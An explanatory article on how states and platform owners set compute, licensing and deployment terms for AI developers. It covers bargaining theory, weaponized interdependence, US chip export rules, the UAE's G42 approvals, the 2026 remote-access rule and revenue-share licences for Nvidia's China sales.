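# How states and platforms impose compute, licensing and deployment conditions on AI developers

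## What AI developers depend on, and how that dependence becomes leverage

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. None of them supplies everything it needs. They buy or rent chips, need legal permission to sell, and reach many of their users through software and contracts that belong to others. Governments control some of these things and platform owners control the rest. Platform owners are companies with compute (computing power), software or distribution that other AI developers need. Both governments and platform owners have used their control to set terms on how developers build, release and sell their models. Most of the prominent disputes over these terms date from 2025 and 2026.

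Leverage is the power to make the other side worse off if it refuses terms. Dependence alone gives little leverage. A developer depends on electricians, for example, but it can hire others. Leverage over a developer depends on the developer's fallback, meaning what it has left if the two sides reach no agreement. An exit option (another cloud, buyer, chip or country to move to) improves the fallback.

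*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) defines power as the ability to induce a firm or government to do something it would otherwise not want to do. The target complies only if it does at least as well by complying as by refusing, a limit called the participation constraint. The stronger party can therefore induce compliance by threatening to make refusal worse or by offering a reward for agreement.

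### From chip to user

Training a model takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that developers buy, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced of these machines. Clayton and colleagues use ASML to explain when a threat to refuse sales is effective. They argue that threatening to withhold its machines from China is powerful only to the extent that China cannot buy or build a close substitute.

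Substitutes are easier to find at some later steps than at others. Most developers don't own enough data centres, so they rent from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Having several providers to choose from helps, but a developer that wants to switch has to find spare capacity, adapt its software to different hardware and perhaps get out of a long contract. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell AI models, so some developers rent from a competitor.

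Regulators can keep a model out of a country or stop its launch, even though they own none of the infrastructure that developers depend on. A developer can escape a regulator only by giving up the market that the regulator governs or by moving its business to another country, and both are expensive.

Large customers have a different kind of leverage because they can threaten to stop buying. The threat works when the seller has few other buyers. Clayton and colleagues point to the sanctions on Russian oil and gas, which did less damage than they might have because China and India kept buying. A developer that has built its whole product around defence contracts probably cannot carry on after losing a ministry as a customer, whereas one with thousands of paying businesses can.

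At the end of the chain, developers depend on companies that control access to users. Apple and Google run the app stores through which people install assistants on their phones, and Meta owns WhatsApp, where a chatbot can reach people who would never install a separate app for it. A developer excluded from one of these reaches fewer people, though it can still offer a website.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, finds that a state's power increases disproportionately as it approaches control of the entire supply of an input. It also estimates that countries could gain much security from fairly limited diversification in key sectors. The estimate is for countries, but the reasoning seems to apply to companies too. It suggests that a developer seeking protection should look first for a second supplier, because even one with a modest share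 of the market may reduce leverage by more than its size would imply.

### Three kinds of condition

The terms that states and platform owners impose fall into three groups, according to what they govern.

Conditions on compute govern who gets chips or cloud capacity and what they must do in return. A government might, for example, allow the sale of chips to a data centre abroad only if the operator reports who rents them.

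Release conditions determine whether a developer may make a finished model available to the public. A regulator might forbid a launch until its own staff have tested whether the model helps people break into computer networks.

Conditions on use after release govern what a model may do and for whom. For example, the contract term at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic lets the department use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the developer's own policy prohibits.

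How much a condition hurts a developer depends on when it applies. A developer that cannot get chips has not yet spent the money on training, and may be able to wait or manage with fewer. If the condition comes just before release, the developer has already paid for the model, and every week of delay gives competitors time to catch up. Release conditions are therefore unusually strong even where the formal power behind them is weak. Conditions on use apply once a company has customers and a reputation, and it can lose either one whether it accepts or refuses.

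One legal instrument can serve more than one of these purposes. An export licence is a condition on compute when it covers a chip and a condition on release when it covers a model, as in the June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The vocabulary of export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *Part 730*, the EAR control any item that warrants control and that no other US agency exclusively controls. People often call these items "dual-use", although not all of them have both civil and military uses.

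An export licence is government permission to send or give access to a controlled item, either abroad or to foreign persons. Only a relatively small percentage of exports under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require a licence application. Whether a sale requires one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the buyer's intended use.

Most of these requirements are public. BIS names foreign buyers of concern on published lists, such as the Entity List, and anyone who takes part in a transaction under the EAR has to observe them. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule, by sending it an is-informed letter. According to guidance to industry from BIS (2024), each letter specifies which items or activities now need a licence, what policy BIS will follow in judging applications, and how to apply. A letter can cover specific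 items going to specific buyers or countries, as well as specific activities of US persons. A company that goes ahead without the licence violates the EAR, just as if it had broken a published rule, and faces administrative or criminal penalties.

The government defends the letters as faster than a published rule, which takes time to draft and gives buyers notice to stock up. In 2022 BIS sent letters to chip companies ahead of its rule of 7 October, which placed new licence requirements on many chip exports and activities involving China. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reported a complaint from a lawyer named Fischer that the items in such letters do not appear on the public control list and that companies do not face equal treatment. A firm with a letter may need a licence for a sale that its competitor can make without one.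 A developer therefore cannot learn its whole legal position by reading the regulations.

The remaining term is the deemed export, the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), such a release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Source code is the form of a program that programmers write and read. The rule excludes object code, the form that a machine runs. So a company in San Francisco that shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa has exported it to India under the rule, and needs a licence if sending the same code to India would need one.

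BIS's *Deemed exports* exempts naturalised citizens and permanent residents of the United States from the rule. It also describes the "deemed re-export", in which a foreign firm that holds controlled American technology passes it to an employee from a third country. AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world, so an export rule can determine which of their employees may work on a project.

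### Bargaining over a fallback

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) is the standard starting point for working out how much a party with leverage can get. Nash considered two parties who can gain by cooperating in more than one way and have to settle on one. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He measured each side's gain relative to what it would have without cooperation, and asked what conditions a reasonable settlement must meet.

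He set three requirements for the deal. There must be no other available deal that both sides would prefer. If some of the deals they didn't choose become unavailable, they must still choose the same one. And if both sides are in identical positions, they must gain equally. Only the deal that maximises the product of the two gains meets all three requirements. When both sides can measure their gains in money and pay each other in it, each gains the same amount compared with having no deal.

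In an invented example, a deal between a developer and a state is worth 100 in total. Without it, the developer has 30 and the state has 50, so the deal creates a surplus of 100 − 30 − 50 = 20. If the developer receives x, the state receives 100 − x, and the product of their gains is (x − 30)(50 − x). That product is largest at x = 40, which gives the state 60 and leaves each side 10 better off than without a deal.

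The second and third rows of the table each change one fallback. In the second, the state threatens to cut off something the developer needs. In the third, the state makes no threat, and the developer has found another buyer.

| Invented case | Developer's fallback | State's fallback | Surplus | Developer gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| State threatens to cut the developer off | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
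| Developer finds a second buyer | 45 | 50 | 5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

In general, the developer's share is 50 plus half the difference between its fallback and the state's. Each unit that a threat takes off the developer's fallback therefore moves half a unit to the state, without the state having to carry out the threat. The second buyer raises the developer's fallback, and so increases its share, even if the developer never sells it anything.

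Under threat, the developer gains 20 by signing, compared with only 10 before, even though it ends up poorer. A developer's eagerness to sign is therefore poor evidence that it likes the terms. With the second buyer, there is a surplus of only 5 to divide, so a small misjudgement on either side could prevent a deal. If the developer's fallback rose above 50, no terms would benefit both sides.

The equal split comes from Nash's assumption that both sides bargain with equal skill, and a state may be able to do better. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, a powerful state can raise its demands up to the point where the target would rather refuse. A state that could make one final offer would leave the developer with barely more than 30 in the first case and 10 in the second. Real settlements presumably fall between the equal split and the final-offer result.

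A state can also demand something other than money. In a further paper, on whether to coerce firms or governments, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a state gains power from demands that burden the target little but are worth a great deal to the state. A duty to report customers could be one such demand. A state that presses a foreign government instead of a firm gives up some of this advantage, but that government may be able to influence companies that the stronger state cannot reach directly.

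### Where the model fails

Nash's paper does not strictly cover the threat in the second row, because it is limited to cases in which neither side can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Nash took up threats in later work, and adding them creates difficulties.

Carrying out a threat also hurts the party that made it. In *Comment*, a reply to Clayton and colleagues, the Columbia political economist Frieden (2026) stresses that export controls shut a country's own firms out of profitable markets. Suppose the state also loses 20 by cutting off the developer, because it relies on the developer as a supplier. The fallbacks are then 10 and 30, and equal division gives 40 and 60, the same as with no threat. A threat improves the state's terms only if carrying it out would hurt the developer more than the state.

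The developer may also not believe the threat. If it thinks there is an even chance that the state is bluffing, and the state would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, the developer's fallback is worth 20 on average and its share is 35, halfway between the results with and without the threat. According to Frieden, a target takes sanctions seriously only if the government behind them can withstand pressure from the domestic groups they would hurt. If a chip restriction cuts American manufacturers off from a large market, they have a reason to lobby against it, and the target can see them do so.

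Nash's bargaining theory does not apply when one side would refuse a term for any amount of money. Nash assumed that preferences are continuous: if a person prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to that person as B. A developer that regards a particular use of its model as plainly wrong may accept no gamble and no sum of money in exchange for allowing it. That rules out every deal that permits the use. If the best remaining deal is worth 75 jointly, less than the 80 that the two sides already have separately, they part, even though an outside accountant would value a deal permitting the use at 100.

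Outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether such a refusal is principled or tactical, because a developer that only wants a better deal has every reason to present its position as a principle. A state's aims are no easier to determine. Frieden warns that no one can infer them from a government's conduct or statements, since both already include strategy, and that they "may be effectively unknowable". The state's fallback value of 50 is therefore the least certain number in the example.

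### Exit and voice

Bargaining theory assigns a value to the exit option, while the economist Albert Hirschman studied how people use it. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two responses to an organisation that treats its customers or members badly: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means staying and trying to change things by complaining, organising or protesting. Managers can see from falling revenue that something is wrong, but they learn what it is through voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work.

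Hirschman argued that easy exit can weaken voice. He had watched the Nigerian railways stay bad despite competition from lorries. The managers could count on public money, so losing customers did not worry them, and the customers who left were the ones who would have complained the loudest. An AI developer can exit by moving its work to another cloud or by no longer serving a country, and it can use voice by lobbying, publishing its objections or going to court. Where it has no substitute, as with the most advanced chips, it has to rely almost entirely on voice.

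In a 1974 review of Hirschman's book, the political theorist Brian Barry objected that it conflated the choice between leaving and staying with the choice between speaking and keeping silent. People can complain as they leave, or stay and say nothing. The objection is especially strong for frontier developers. The railway story depends on a crowd of customers whose most vocal members leave first, and there is no such crowd when one large company faces one government. In that case, the possibility of leaving makes a complaint more likely to be heard, as Hirschman acknowledged and as the second buyer in the invented example illustrates. A developer can sue the government while keeping open the option of leaving.

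### Weaponized interdependence

Some relationships are much harder to leave than others. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces this to the shape of economic networks. Businesses tend to connect to whatever is already well connected, because a service with many users is worth more to each of them and because central systems are cheaper to run. Over time a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. Although nobody designs these hubs as weapons, a state with legal authority over one can use it to watch what passes through or to shut others out. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else, and the second the chokepoint effect.

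Besides having the hub in its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman test this on two networks. In SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments, the United States and its allies could gather information and cut countries off. On the internet, the United States could gather information on a vast scale but had no institutions for ordering its companies to cut others out. For chips, it has such an institution in BIS, with its licensing powers.

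The theory concerns states that coerce other states, so it needs some adjustment for AI developers. A developer can be either the target or the hub. When Meta decides who may run a chatbot on WhatsApp, it uses the chokepoint on its own account, with no state involved. The distinction between networks and two-sided relationships still applies, however. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, observes that a party has more ways out of a two-sided relationship than out of a system-wide network. Renting from one cloud among several resembles a two-sided relationship, while relying on a chip for which a whole industry has written its software is closer to being in a network.

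Drezner's introductory chapter to the book he edited with Farrell and Newman also raises the most serious objection, which is that weaponized interdependence often achieves little and that using it can destroy the leverage it provides. Russia had uneven results when it used its gas pipelines to extract concessions from its neighbours. China apparently succeeded when it withheld rare-earth minerals from Japan in 2010, but doing so weakened its ability to coerce in the long run. The first Trump administration nearly bankrupted the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and the Russian aluminium producer Rusal without meaning to. Drezner adds that commentators now call almost anything "weaponized", which makes the threat look larger than it is.

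Farrell and Newman concede much of this. States stay in a network only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and the American move against ZTE appears to have prompted Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. They would disagree about timing, because they hold that established networks change slowly and withstand efforts to disrupt them in the short to medium term. A developer in the middle of a dispute cannot build a replacement for Nvidia or TSMC in the weeks before a launch, and it doesn't help that the chokepoint may be weaker in ten years.

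A state that controls a chokepoint has more to worry about in the long run. Farrell and Newman, drawing on Drezner, argue that the United States would most plausibly lose its position if allies concluded that Washington was abusing it and defected, because allies are the most likely to control important hubs themselves or to be able to build alternatives. Some allies already control hubs in the chip supply chain, since ASML answers to the Dutch government and TSMC to Taiwan's.

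## US chip export licences and the conditions on Gulf AI companies

The United States usually controls foreign AI companies' access to chips through export licences. Because BIS can refuse a licence, it can also set conditions for granting one, and those conditions can cover much more than the shipment. Between 2024 and 2026, for example, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 went from a customer that many in Washington distrusted to one that could import advanced Nvidia chips without a licence. G42 and its government made concessions along the way.

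Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that licences for companies like G42 were contentious partly because these companies might serve Chinese customers. G42's first concessions addressed that worry. It promised to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and said it had sold its holdings in Chinese firms. In 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*), in a deal that came with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

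Giving up Huawei equipment also weakened G42's later bargaining position. A buyer that already runs Huawei equipment can threaten, with some credibility, to buy more. Once G42 committed to removing it, that threat was weaker, and G42 still depended on Washington's approval for each large order of American chips. Microsoft's stake probably had mixed effects. It gave G42 an influential American ally, but Microsoft is subject to American law and was well placed to see how G42 used its machines.

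### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace much of this case-by-case judgement with fixed rules. Its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's location. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries could import without limit, unless their parent company came from an embargoed country. BIS would presume refusal for Macau and for 23 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The rule capped exports to all other countries.

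BIS set the default cap at 790 million total processing performance (TPP) per country. TPP combines how many operations a chip can do per second with the length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, the cap is roughly 49,000 H100s. A government that gave satisfactory security commitments could raise its country's cap by up to 100%.

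Data-centre operators could get more chips by accepting conditions on how they operated. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two kinds of approval. A "universal validated end user", open to companies from the United States and certain allies, could build data centres almost anywhere under a single authorisation. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country elsewhere. A "national validated end user" could come from any country not under an arms embargo, but its approval covered only specified places and a specified scale. Both had to report to BIS. Small buyers avoided most of these requirements because each could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

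The UAE was in the capped group, together with India, Israel and Poland. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), calculated that a company with national validated status could get close to 300,000 H100s, more than six times its whole country's allocation. A company without that status had to race other importers for what was left of the country's quota. To qualify, a company had to re-examine its compliance programme and its business with embargoed countries. The rule therefore offered G42 a route to that many chips, and would have required much the same break with China that G42 had already begun.

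On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The Commerce Department objected that the rule burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Most of those countries benefited immediately, because BIS went back to requiring licences for only about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Poland, like other NATO members, was not among them. Exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia did require licences, so both countries had to bargain for access to chips.

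### Licences by agreement

President Trump visited the Gulf in the same month, and the United States and the UAE agreed a framework for AI cooperation that included a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Freifeld, a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Under the old rule, even a doubled cap would have allowed only about 99,000 H100s, so the main buyers would have needed validated status for an agreement on that scale. Abandoning the rule let the president offer the chips himself. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman (2026) places the sales in a wider policy of "Compute Diplomacy" that took firmer shape after the visit.

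Six months later, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 itself. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the announcement to 19 November 2025. Each approval was probably larger than the default cap of 790 million TPP that would have applied to the entire UAE. Thirty-five thousand chips exceed that cap if each has more than about 1.4 times the TPP of an H100, and the GB300 is much newer and more powerful.

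Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list in its statement. The statement said BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them and would monitor compliance, which suggests that some details were still open when the department announced the sales. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether G42 and Humain accepted the same terms, or whether either accepted more than the Diffusion Rule would have required.

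The UAE got much better terms in July 2026, when BIS's rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved it into a group made up mostly of close American allies. The rule let Emirati government agencies, G42 and G42's subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries got the same treatment in the UAE: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies, including Anthropic, still need a licence or can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on such a request after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. For MGX, an Emirati investment company, BIS promised only to look favourably on licence applications involving it.

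G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. By then G42 and Core42 must either have become US companies or apply for approval as any other Emirati firm would. The rule does not define a US company. Becoming one could require G42 to change its ownership or where it is legally based, whereas security and reporting terms govern how a buyer uses its chips.

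The chip approvals also carry an investment condition, although the rule gives no figure for it. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the approvals as subject to the UAE's renewed commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The rule's closest wording is in its summary, which refers to access "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout".

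### What each side gets from a rule or a deal

A buyer could read the Diffusion Rule and work out roughly how many chips it might get and what it would have to do for them. That matters a lot to anyone planning a data centre, which takes years to build and is of little use without chips. The rule would have limited the total computing power in each capped country, and its 75% requirement would have kept most of the largest operators' chips in the United States or allied countries. But the United States could not easily have used the rule to ask different buyers for different concessions. For example, a country could not have raised its cap by offering to invest in American data centres.

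Deals remove that restriction, so the United States can ask each buyer for whatever that buyer is best able to give. The UAE has capital, so its terms included investment. A country with a lot to offer can also get more than a formula would give it, as the UAE seems to have done, though it has less assurance that the terms will last.

The administration's strongest argument is that selling chips on American terms keeps other countries building on American technology. The Commerce Department said it would keep supporting exports of the "American AI technology stack" to allies. The administration could also argue that the UAE has earned some trust, because BIS keeps an export control officer there and the July rule describes the country as a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods.

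Discretionary licensing makes it hard for outsiders to tell a good bargain from a favour. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that "the UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" had secretly bought a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, a Trump crypto company. She also cited reported concerns that technology might leak to China. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Warren's statement does not show that the stake influenced the decision, but she would have had much less to object to if the US had used a published cap that applied equally to India and Poland.

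Licence-free access also removes the chance that agencies had under licensing to argue against each application from a buyer they distrusted. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration about companies like G42. The main occasion for that debate is now 6 April 2027, when the exemption expires. The expiry date preserves much of Washington's leverage, provided G42 believes that the government would let the exemption lapse after American companies have planned around it.

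### Could the Gulf have gone elsewhere?

China was the obvious alternative supplier. Chinese companies have the easiest access to Chinese chips, so they provide some of the best evidence on whether those chips were a real substitute for American ones. According to Tom's Hardware, the South China Morning Post found that some Chinese AI firms had bought restricted American chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One unnamed source told the newspaper that the quantity was probably in the hundreds of thousands, but this is only a guess. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes a second route, in which companies from China and other restricted places rented computing power from data centres abroad, including in Southeast Asia.

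Chinese companies would hardly go to this trouble if domestic chips served them as well. They may have done it because Chinese chips were scarce rather than inferior, but scarcity would also have limited what China could export to the Gulf. A Gulf company with modest needs could perhaps have managed with Chinese hardware, but one that wanted to train frontier models, or to host OpenAI and Microsoft, could not have relied on it without putting its American supply at risk. The Chinese option was probably most useful to the Gulf because it gave Washington a reason to worry.

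Capital gave the UAE more leverage. The July rule values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion and names AI among the sectors that benefit. The role of energy is harder to assess. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and the Gulf's ability to supply it helps explain why American companies want to build there. This gives those companies a reason to press Washington for easier licences, and Frieden thinks such domestic pressure weakens a threat. But the rule does not cite the UAE's power supply as a reason for the upgrade.

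A comparison with Saudi Arabia suggests that money and energy were not enough to get a country into the favoured group. Saudi Arabia has plenty of both, and Humain got the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025, but Saudi Arabia was not in the group after July 2026. Neither was Israel. Freifeld notes that the UAE would be the only member that belongs to none of the multilateral export-control regimes, the agreements through which supplier countries coordinate their controls. BIS justified the exception mainly by military partnership, especially the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. These published reasons may not be the real ones, but they fit the difference between the UAE and Saudi Arabia better than wealth does.

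### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) next tried to stop the trade in chips through third countries, which shows how much Chinese companies wanted American hardware. It had already dealt with purchases by subsidiaries. Its guidance of 31 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) told exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company was. A Chinese developer could still train a model on Nvidia chips by renting them in another country.

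BIS released its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. It took effect three days later, with BIS taking comments afterwards. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know that it provides, or will provide, a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restriction as covering data centres in the embargoed countries, but the rule's text applies to data centres "wherever located".

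"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which TechCrunch estimates is equivalent to 750 H100s, far less than the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among sites that function as one pool. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it does not think they pose the same threat.

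The rule also covers chips already in place. If a data centre begins serving Chinese customers on this scale after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners or operators of data centres that were already doing so must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes this as a new area of regulation, since the controls previously covered the physical shipment of chips and servers.

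BIS cannot inspect every data centre, so it requires chip exporters to do much of the checking. An exporter has to obtain information about how a data centre vets its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls those customers. Holland & Knight warn that if the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a restricted use.

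A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, subject to reports that the law firm Katten describes as monthly in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under export controls. This gives governments that want to keep their data-centre industries a reason to police them for the US.

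The UAE is not one of the five, and the companies on its approved list keep their exemption. But the exemption does not override the controls in part 744 of the regulations, which are based on how a buyer uses its chips or for whom, and BIS put the new data-centre control in that part. So G42 can import chips without a licence, but it apparently could not rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese companies without one. The November rule addresses the old objection to G42's licences, that it might serve Chinese customers, more directly than the July rule did.

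### What prompted the rule

Some of the trade press links the rule to the resignation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom*, 2026), four days before BIS released the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around him, and Johnson also points out how close together the events were.

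The reasons are much less certain. The New York Times had reported that Huang had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, and that American intelligence suspected her of working for China. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports of his affairs (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). Beijing denies the allegation of spying, according to The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*. Huang apologised to employees for being unfaithful to his wife but named no one. Nvidia opened a review and said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or its own secrets had been compromised. Megaspeed said it took its duty to comply with American export controls "extremely seriously".

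The rule would probably have come without the scandal, though perhaps later. It is 132 pages long, The National Law Review calls it "long-awaited", and BIS had been closing related gaps since at least May. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), found that people in the industry had generally expected some of the changes but not others. The firm also describes worldwide concern about chips reaching China and predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. The scandal would have added to both, and the Times first reported the intelligence findings in October, so officials had some weeks to speed up or toughen a draft. BIS's summary doesn't mention Huang or Megaspeed, but BIS did disclose that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

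## Chinese developers under US chip limits and Beijing's own rules

A Chinese AI developer can lawfully import an advanced Nvidia chip only if the US government licenses the export and the Chinese government allows the import. Since 2025, each government has blocked chips that the other was willing to let through, and developers have had little say in either decision.

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind the V3 and R1 models, trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*. Nvidia had made the H800, which had slower connections between chips, for China after Washington restricted its flagship H100 in October 2022. A year later Washington banned the H800 as well, and Nvidia then designed a still weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20.

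### A licence for a share of revenue

On 9 April 2025, BIS told Nvidia in an is-informed letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia said the government had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", Export Compliance Daily reported. AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, came under the same restriction. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and its filing to investors is the only public record of the letter, according to The National Law Review.

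The administration reversed its position in July, about three months after saying the restriction would last indefinitely. The Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences on 8 August, according to GMT8 Press, which relays the Financial Times. Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the two chips in China. Export-control specialists told the Financial Times that no American company had agreed to anything like it before. Nvidia responded publicly that "We follow rules the U.S. government sets", according to TechTarget's *Trump fee for Nvidia, AMD China exports could face legal battle*. Since the April letter, Nvidia's alternative had been to sell no H20s in China, so keeping 85% of the revenue was clearly better for the company.

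In December 2025 President Trump offered similar terms for a much better chip, the H200, at a price of 25%. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes the H200 as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. BIS had until then presumed that it would refuse licences for the H200. Its rule of 15 January 2026 replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, on several conditions:

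- Nvidia may not send China and Macau more than half the quantity that it ships to American customers for use at home.
- The exports may not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they go to China.
- Chinese buyers have to follow export-compliance procedures, including screening.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out these terms. They include nine certifications, according to the National Law Review. One requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

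The administration did not extend the sales to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Its best argument for selling the H200 is that Chinese developers who can buy a fairly good American chip have less reason to help Huawei build a rival. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a congressional hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, as The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials are concerned that the administration is negotiating national security decisions in exchange for revenue or trade concessions. They also say this could be seen as a break with past practice,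 because the United States used to reject Beijing's efforts to negotiate on such terms.

### Can the government charge for a licence?

A revenue share faces two legal obstacles. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, forbids any fee "in connection with" an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. One former official told Export Compliance Daily in August 2025 that the legal authority for the 15% payment was "murky", even if the companies had agreed to it outside the licensing process. The White House was still working out the legality and mechanics at the time, according to Tom's Hardware.

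For the H200, the administration found a different way to collect the money. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China, but the January rule requires them to be tested there. A presidential proclamation issued the day before the rule took effect puts a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States. Formally, the payment is an import duty under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security.

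The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) covers arguments on both sides. A defender of the tariff could argue that it looks less like a charge for exporting because it might also apply to some chips imported for American use, and because a manufacturer could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents on tariffs.

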